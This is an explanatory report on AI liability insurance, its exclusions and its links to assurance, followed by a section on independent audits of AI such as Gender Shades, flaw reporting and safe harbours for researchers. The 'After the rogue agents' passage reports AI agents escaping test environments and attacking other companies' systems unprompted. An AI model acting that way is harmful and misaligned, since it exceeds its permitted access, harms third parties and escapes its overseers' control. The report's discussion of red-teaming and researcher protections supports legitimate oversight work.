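Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, make the same case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They recall that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. American car insurers set up a research institute in 1959 that developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Road deaths per mile fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, though better roads and medicine presumably helped too. AIUC would profit if insurers took up this role again, since it develops the standards, audits and risk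 models that AI insurers need.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also co-wrote the critique of cyber insurance, reject the idea in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They think most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Suppose, with invented figures, that buying insurance makes a company careless enough to raise its yearly risk of an accident from 2 to 3 per cent, and the insurer's rules then bring it down to 2.3 per cent. The rules have reduced the risk, but it is still higher than if the company had never bought insurance. Competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety, because a rival that spent nothing on it can offer the safer clients a lower price.

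Trout answers that many companies take too little care even without insurance. AI developers are racing for customers, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them before they had paid for all the harm. An insurer can make them more careful than they would be without cover. Studies of pollution insurance offer some support. Cover for frequent small leaks seems sometimes to have made companies more careless, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them safer.

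The two sides agree on much. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and Trout accepts that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety. Trout also thinks a premium based only on a company's size and use of AI would do some good, because companies that used more AI would pay more. However, such a premium would not reward companies for making their AI safer, only for using less of it.

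Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance, with the insurer carrying out or commissioning the safety assessment. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas an auditor hired by the developer gets its fee either way. Insurers would also charge more for models that were hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to grant assessors access.

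### Losses too large to insure

That incentive disappears when a loss is larger than the insurer can pay. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, while the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil acknowledges that an insurer facing a loss that large would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore limits compulsory insurance to losses that private companies can cover, and wants public oversight of the most extreme risks to continue.

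Nuclear power shows how insurers and an industry can share a very large loss. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an American nuclear accident under the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor operators then share a second, much larger layer, regardless of which one had the accident. The Act caps liability at the total of the two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. Weil suggests a similar shared layer for AI developers, so that each would have a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

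Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual now uses those inspections to help set premiums. Serious incidents have since become much rarer. But Three Mile Island's operator already had liability cover from a specialist insurer when the accident happened, so insurance did not guarantee safety. Insurance was also not the only pressure on operators, because federal regulators could revoke their licences.

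The nuclear industry also offers some evidence that insurers can price a disaster they have rarely seen. In the 1970s, insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. However, unlike reactors, AI models change every few months.

Governments sometimes have to step in because insurers stop covering a risk. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because banks often lend only to insured borrowers. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government now shares extreme losses with insurers, within a total limit of $100 billion a year. CSIS proposes a layered federal guarantee for AI failures that hit many companies at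 once, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort.

A state guarantee could keep businesses running after a disaster, but it could also make developers less careful beforehand. Trout's example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careless oil company pays the same rate as a careful one. To avoid this with AI, the government would have to charge developers according to their risk, and would need people who could measure it.

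### What insurers need from assurance

Partnership on AI studied demand for assurance and concluded that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for getting companies to buy assurance. Developing AI insurance requires many of the same things as developing AI assurance. Insurance also mainly suits legal liability, so it offers little protection against harms that nobody can sue over.

Partnership on AI still expects a "virtuous circle" in the longer term, in which companies with independent assurance pay lower premiums, others order audits to get the same savings, and insurers learn more from the results. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, supports this model but accepts that methods of measuring AI risk are still maturing. This admission is somewhat more credible because Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI insurance. Pratt reports that fewer specialists at the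 Glasgow workshop chose promoting insurance as a promising remedy than chose legislation.

Without independent evidence, even a careful company may pay too much for insurance. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports the reinsurance broker's concern that insurers will charge extra for uncertainty if developers keep their most capable models from outside evaluators. In the invented example, doubling the loading to 60 per cent would raise the careful company's premium from £78,000 to £96,000. This £18,000 increase would exceed the £12,000 it had gained from the audit.

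Governments could supply some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to report AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff believe mandatory reporting of cyberattacks could have started twenty years earlier if officials had not expected insurers to collect the data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who are far more hopeful about insurance, also want the law to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents.

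## Which AI losses do insurers now cover, and which do they exclude?

Many ordinary business policies still cover losses involving AI because they don't exclude them. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding losses from generative AI. Regulators have let many insurers use it, but it isn't clear how many policies contain it. Specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI, with limits that rarely exceed $50 million.

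### Cover by default

Insurers speak of "silent AI" when a policy covers an AI loss without mentioning AI. If a company's chatbot leaks personal data, its cyber insurance may pay as it would for any other leak. The law firm Jones Day writes in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* that employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool, and that directors' and officers' insurance may cover a company sued for exaggerating what its AI can do.

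This arrangement is risky for both sides because the customer can't be sure of being paid and the insurer never charged for the risk. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares silent AI to "silent cyber". About twenty years ago insurers realised that standard policies were covering hacks and data breaches they had not priced. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks the same is happening with AI, only faster, because AI can turn one error into thousands. For example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line could pass a whole batch of faulty goods before anyone noticed.

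Some insurers don't treat AI as a separate risk. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for British buyers, calls AI "a multiplier of existing insured perils". But Chubb and other insurers have also sought permission to exclude AI from American policies. Chubb may well intend to keep covering most AI losses while reserving the right to refuse the worst.

### Three optional exclusions

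American companies commonly buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or copyright infringement in an advertisement. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most of these policies are based. Its three exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to add one to a policy.

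| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a trained system able to create content or responses. The phrase "arising out of" could remove a lot of cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may also apply when a consultant or supplier used the AI.

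The forms would make little difference to a bank whose chatbot wrongly told customers they could skip a payment. The customers' losses would be purely financial, and general liability insurance doesn't usually cover those. An American bank would turn instead to its professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, which covers mistakes in services.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

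The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an AI exclusion for that kind of policy, for directors' and officers' insurance, and for fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also excludes claims that a company failed to recognise AI content from someone else, and claims about the company's own AI policies.

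Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would clearly apply to a hiring tool that only scores applicants. Under ISO's definition, lawyers could argue over whether a score is a "response".

CSIS points out that the word "alleged" might let an insurer refuse a claim just because the person suing says AI was involved. Courts may not accept this, because they are supposed to read exclusions narrowly, as Jones Day notes. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, said in July that there was not yet a leading case on how judges would interpret the new exclusions.

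Neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's exclusion makes an exception for companies with good controls, so neither rewards assurance. But Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurers' filings, expects some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a client discloses and an auditor can check, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by the Big "I", an American association of insurance agents.

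### Filed, approved or used?

Most American insurers must file new policy wording with each state's insurance regulator before using it. Rosanes reports the most detailed count of generative AI exclusions, by the insurance seller Trades Coverage. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, covering the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 (58 per cent) were in force.

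The number of records doesn't show how many policies include the exclusion. An insurer that files one form in 20 states could create 20 records without adding the form to any policy, while one record in a large state could affect thousands of customers. The count therefore does not support the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

State regulators granted more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026). CSIS says the figure covers requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

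LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, repeated the figure in July without crediting anyone and wrote that insurers had won approval in all 50 states. The 50-state claim conflicts with the count that found no record in Minnesota. LaPorte is the marketing chief of Morphisec, a security company that benefits if businesses worry about uninsured AI.

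Insuraviews gives a very different approval rate. In filings from 1 January to 21 April, it found that regulators had approved over 41 per cent of generative AI exclusions and refused fewer than 1 per cent. If the rest were still undecided, regulators had approved about 98 per cent of those they had decided (41 ÷ 42). The rates may differ because the two analyses covered different insurers and dates or treated undecided requests differently. Both suggest that regulators seldom refuse. When they do, according to the Big "I", the usual reasons include wording that is too broad or doesn't define generative AI.

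An insurer that has an approved exclusion might not use it. The Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might apply only to its riskiest clients, or never. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

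*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, which sells the replacement cover, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately.

A company can lose cover even when its policy has no obvious exclusion. Some insurers put a low cap on AI losses within a larger policy. Others narrow a definition or change the questions on an application form, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. A company may then hold four policies that each cover part of an AI incident, but none that covers the most expensive part.

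CSIS illustrates such gaps with a chart that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published in October 2025. The chart sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes the situation look worse than it is, because a company needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss. For example, an employment policy is supposed to cover biased hiring, so it hardly matters that a cyber policy doesn't.

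### Policies that name AI

Insurers call cover "affirmative" when the policy expressly includes a risk. PYMNTS lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the companies selling separate AI liability policies. The policies' limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Some of these policies come through Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates share risks. Armilla and Testudo are "coverholders", authorised by insurers at Lloyd's to sell policies on their behalf. The Big "I" reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that Testudo's policy pays when a generative AI system's output causes someone else a financial loss, an injury or property damage. It also covers defamation, infringement of intellectual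 property and accidental disclosure of protected information.

Testudo's policy covers financial losses from wrong answers, so it would suit a bank that bought a chatbot. But it wouldn't cover the vendor that built the chatbot on another company's model, because Testudo turns away businesses that develop or customise AI systems. Testudo also promises not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to sell but means a company can get AI cover without any independent assessment of its AI.

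Other insurers ask for more before providing cover. Beazley's underwriters require clients to answer questions about AI governance, and Munich Re has insured the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every AI agent a client runs, blocking bad decisions and backing the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor had just raised $10 million, which two or three large claims could use up unless it passes some of the risk to other insurers.

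A cyber insurance questionnaire would miss most of what goes wrong with AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies evidence to underwriters, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, she reports that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92 per cent. Two-step login can establish who is using a system, but not whether the system's answer is right, so the bank's chatbot could give its false advice on a secure network. Kenneally did the classification herself and would gain from a demand for new evidence, but her reasoning is persuasive.

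In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent extra for AI cover. Small firms may struggle to find any. Trades Coverage found no separate policy approved by state regulators that would replace the cover American building contractors lose under the ISO forms.

### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

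AIUC, the start-up that helps insurers price AI risks, has tied insurance to assurance more closely than most. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society domain concerns harm to people other than the customer, such as harm from a cyberattack that an agent helped carry out.

AIUC issues a certificate only after an outside auditor has examined a company's policies and controls and testers have repeatedly tried to make its agent misbehave, for instance by leaking data or inventing facts. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices and voice agents, obtained insurance for its agents on the basis of this process.

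The tests are a real improvement on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which an organisation can earn without anyone attacking its chatbot. Testers repeat them at least once a quarter after certification, which gives them a chance to notice when a new model changes an agent's behaviour. But if the developer updated the bank's model the day after a test, the next test could be nearly three months away.

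AIUC revises the standard regularly to keep up with attacks on AI agents, which change quickly, so buyers need to know which version a supplier met and when. An agent that passed in February may not have been tested against an attack that AIUC added in the summer.

The more serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. A stricter standard would mean fewer certified companies, and probably fewer policies. A competitor might also object that the standard favours AIUC's way of measuring risk.

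AIUC's founders argue that insurance corrects this conflict, because lenient certificates lead to claims that insurers have to pay. AIUC also uses outside auditors, so it doesn't do all the checking itself. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on whose money is at risk. Munich Re loses its own money if it misjudges the mortgage tool. A company that arranges policies for other insurers gets its commission at once, and suffers later only if those insurers stop working with it. AIUC could reassure outsiders by publishing how many agents fail and letting the insurers that pay the claims repeat a sample of the tests.

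### The leading developers largely insure themselves

Frontier developers face lawsuits far larger than the cover they can buy. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying it from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

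Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can put money aside for bad years and pass part of the risk to reinsurers. But unless a reinsurer takes a large share, no outsider stands to lose enough from a developer's mistakes to have a strong financial reason to inspect its models.

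Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a vendor pays $200,000 a year for a model and a fault in it causes $5 million of losses, the vendor can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Leading developers promise to protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but for most other harms, the vendor or the bank must find its own insurance.

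### After the rogue agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems without being instructed to. Insurers had to consider whether their cyber policies would cover such an attack. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system fits the definition of an attacker, and how policies apply to damage that a company's own agent causes using access the company gave it. A policy that pays only for unauthorised access might not cover that damage.

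In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes his colleague Nick Studer, who thinks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. If an accountant relies on an AI summary and gives bad tax advice, for example, both the AI and the accountant have made a mistake. Marsh's executives have a commercial reason to resist exclusions because their clients want wide cover, but the difficulty Studer describes would also be a problem for insurers, who may have to pay lawyers to argue about the cause of every disputed claim.

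Insurers were still working out their response at the end of the year. Lyons, writing in December, considers the exclusions a rational reaction to uncertainty and expects new disputes over their scope.

### Do certified systems cause fewer losses?

There have been too few claims to give a reliable answer. Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date". Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involved companies that merely use AI. Those companies are the most likely to ask a supplier for a certificate.

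The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to data that an editor's note in Carrier Management traces to Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Growth from a small base can produce large percentages, and a lawsuit may not lead to a loss.

Suppose 500 certified companies each have a 1.2 per cent annual chance of a claim, and 500 uncertified ones each have a 2 per cent chance. An insurer should expect six claims from the first group and ten from the second. But the gap would typically vary by about four claims through luck alone, so one year's figures would be weak evidence of a real difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, the insurer would need about 3,900 companies in each group. Even then, if many of them used the same model, one fault could distort the results.

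Careful companies may also be more likely to seek a certificate. They would have fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing, so an insurer measuring its effect would have to compare companies that were similar before certification.

Certification could not have prevented some of the largest losses. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake of its executives, which testing Arup's own AI would not have stopped. CSIS attributes both losses to AI that confidently generates false content, but that description fits neither. It does fit another of CSIS's examples, in which Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars over wrong information from its chatbot.

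## What do academics and other independent researchers add?

Independent researchers develop assurance methods, test products without waiting to be invited, check whether assurance works, and train people to do it. Journalists and campaigners do some of the same work, often with more effect. In the best-known case, an academic audit of face-analysis software led three companies to reduce their software's errors within months. Most academic audits have no visible result like this, and many AI companies still reserve the right to ban people who test their products.

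### Methods, uninvited audits, criticism and training

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of York have built the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, a free tool for writing "assurance cases". An assurance case starts with a claim about a system, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The bank in the earlier example might claim that its chatbot treats customers in debt fairly. It would have to show that the chatbot states the rules on missed payments correctly and that staff retest it after every update. Readers can see if no test records support the claim about retesting, but the tool cannot assess the quality of the evidence.

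Independent researchers can also test a product without the company's consent, which leaves them free to choose their questions and publish their findings. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count only such work as external auditing. By their definition, the auditors that platforms hire under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are internal, because they have a contract with the company they examine.

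Academics have also supplied much of the evidence on whether compulsory audits work. Wright and colleagues looked for the audits required in New York and found audits missing, and Solarova and colleagues compared the tests used in European audits. Audited companies and their auditors would have had little reason to pay for either study.

Universities also train future assessors, and evidence from other fields suggests that training matters. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Judging an AI system is probably harder than judging a kitchen, so untrained AI auditors may disagree even more.

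### How an uninvited audit changed face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ sold software that labelled a face in a photograph as male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three using the same access as any customer. They first made a new test set, because the existing ones showed mostly light-skinned people. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into "lighter" and "darker" halves.

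| Error rate (per cent) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The first column depends heavily on who is in the test set. Darker women made up 21.3 per cent of the portraits, darker men 25.0 per cent, lighter women 23.3 per cent and lighter men 30.3 per cent. Microsoft's overall rate is the average weighted by those shares:

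0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3 per cent

In IJB-A, a US government test set, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same software would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2 per cent while still misclassifying one in five darker-skinned women.

The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, which are harder to analyse than posed portraits.

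They sent the three companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named them in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, by which time all three had released new versions. It also tested two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, 2018 |
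|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have been improving, from a worse start. The comparison therefore can't prove that the other three companies improved because they were named. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them. Naming several competitors together probably helped, because none of them wanted to be the last to fix the problem.

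The second test also showed that IBM had reported a flattering error rate. IBM put the rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5 per cent after its update, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. IBM also created a new problem when it responded to the criticism by assembling a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

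The US standards agency NIST had tested face recognition regularly for years, but those tests didn't measure racial differences. In 2015 it also compared gender-labelling software across ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. After two academics showed in *Gender Shades* that racial differences were worth investigating, NIST examined how well 189 algorithms, most of the industry, could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. It could test on this scale because companies submitted their algorithms to it. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. This finding mattered more than the original one about gender labels because a false match can lead police to the wrong suspect.

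In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. Protests over racial injustice were the immediate cause, so the audits were only part of the reason for these decisions.

### Which audits have consequences?

*Gender Shades* was unusual, because the effects of academic audits are often unclear, according to a review by Birhane and colleagues. They compared 341 academic studies, published by computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government agencies. Academic researchers typically treated publication as the goal and seldom demanded a specific change. Among studies of particular products or algorithms, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned "bias" but only 14 per cent mentioned "accountability".

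Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by the American news organisations ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement that stopped Facebook using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and the British non-profit Foxglove helped to stop the Home Office using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

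These audits named a specific target and reached people with the power to act. By contrast, when the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, critics found the result too general to support any demand. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from the review that auditors need to state the problem they are addressing and what they want to achieve, as well as how they will measure it.

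The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues compared two of the news organisations most prominent in auditing AI with hundreds of ordinary conference papers. They also left out general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some of the most influential academic audits appear. Academic work can take years to have an effect, and journalists may use methods that academics developed. The review is therefore better evidence about what successful audits have in common than about which profession is best at them.

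### What outside auditors need

Raji and colleagues compared 13 existing audit systems, in areas from organic food to nursing homes, to find out what AI auditors lack. All 13 give auditors access to confidential information. Outside researchers who study AI usually have no such right and may face legal threats for trying to gather data themselves. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertising algorithm, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

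Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the greatest weakness in AI auditing, and they reject trade secrets as an excuse for it. In NIST's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their models through a special interface, so NIST can measure the results without examining the models' inner workings.

Auditors also need a way to choose targets, since the public often doesn't know where organisations use algorithms. A national incident reporting system could direct auditors to products that attract repeated complaints. But its operators would need to seek out reports, because people in poorer neighbourhoods tend to complain less, even about the condition of their streets. Auditors should then ask a precise question about their target. For example, it is easier to establish whether an advertising system violates a particular clause of housing law than whether it is biased,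 and easier to act on the answer.

Finally, people need to be able to find the results, so Raji and colleagues propose a register of every audit, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. They would extend access to journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics may favour new questions over those that matter to the people affected. Wider access creates more opportunities for abuse, so an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor would lose their credentials.

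Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and the researchers examined each feature separately. They acknowledge that the features may depend on one another. For example, access may achieve little if the auditor is not independent.

### How to report a flaw in an AI system

Software security already has a procedure for outsiders who discover a flaw. They report it privately to the company, which confirms it and gets some time to fix it before they tell the public. Buolamwini and Gebru followed much the same steps with the face-analysis companies.

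Flaws in AI are harder to report than security holes. An attack on a security hole usually works every time, but a chatbot may give a wrong answer only occasionally. Suppose the bank's chatbot makes its false promise in 1 per cent of conversations about missed payments. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 300 attempts. If the bank's staff try twice and see nothing wrong, they may dismiss the report. The finder may also not know whether to tell the bank, the vendor or the model's developer, and other companies' products may have the same fault.

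In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes to deal with such problems. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only security flaws, and protect the people who submit them. A shared system would pass each report to every organisation that the flaw might affect. This last change could be the most useful to the bank, because a report about another company's chatbot might warn it about its own.

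### Terms of service and safe harbours

Reporting is of little use if the testing itself breaks a company's rules. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept that promise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), explains that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research. A researcher who tried to get round a chatbot's safeguards risked losing their account or being sued, even if they only wanted to report the weakness. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such research.

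*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that LLM terms of use have tended to become stricter over time. Some prohibit whole subjects, which has prevented academics from testing certain models in sensitive uses such as police interviews. The paper proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

A company can already promise not to punish researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for this purpose. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith research and to waive any terms that would interfere with it. If somebody else sues, the company will help make known that the researcher acted in good faith. Researchers must try to avoid causing harm, and they could lose protection if they demand payment for their findings or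 use the research to build a rival product.

The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, a researcher testing the chatbot would be protected from action by the bank, but not by the developer of the underlying model. The statement also doesn't expressly guarantee that a researcher can keep their account. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that safe harbours protect researchers from suspension as well as from lawsuits, provided they can show that they followed the rules.

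American law gives researchers less certainty. The US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the law did not apply to common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this gives researchers an argument to use in court but no immunity, and other techniques may still break that law or laws against hacking. The new state laws on frontier developers don't provide a safe harbour either.

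### Europe's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to use public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. "Vetted" researchers can also request data that the public cannot see. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request.

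Researchers' right to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet received any data. Even public data can be hard to get. The Commission has provisionally found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to it.

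Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that OpenAI's new duties for ChatGPT include opening internal data to vetted researchers. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Researchers may therefore have no right to data on conversations that don't involve a search.

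### Time, money and independence

Academic publishing is slow for a product that changes every few weeks. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the face-analysis software in April and May 2017, and the public learned the results nine months later. A paper that takes that long today may describe a chatbot that its developer has already replaced. Researchers can post their findings earlier, but readers then have to judge work that other experts haven't checked.

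Tests may also differ from ordinary use. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that answer health questions, explains that researchers often use the interface for software developers because it is easier to automate than the public website, which limits the number of questions and tries to block automated visitors. But the public version may remember a user's earlier conversations or have extra safety filters. A study could therefore report dangerous advice that patients would never receive, or miss dangerous advice that they do receive.

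Some academics depend on the industry they study. Birhane and colleagues found that many prominent audits were collaborations with large technology companies, which usually examined their own systems. Collaboration can give researchers access they would not otherwise get, but these papers rarely called for systemic change. A company's employees can criticise its products, as Gebru did when she worked for Microsoft Research and *Gender Shades* exposed the errors in Microsoft's software. But they may not always be free to publish. Raji and colleagues report that Google later dismissed members of its own AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models.

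University researchers may also need free or discounted use of a developer's models, because running thousands of test questions can be expensive. A developer that disliked the results could refuse to renew the arrangement. Public funding for computing would reduce this dependence, but researchers would still need permission for many of their tests.

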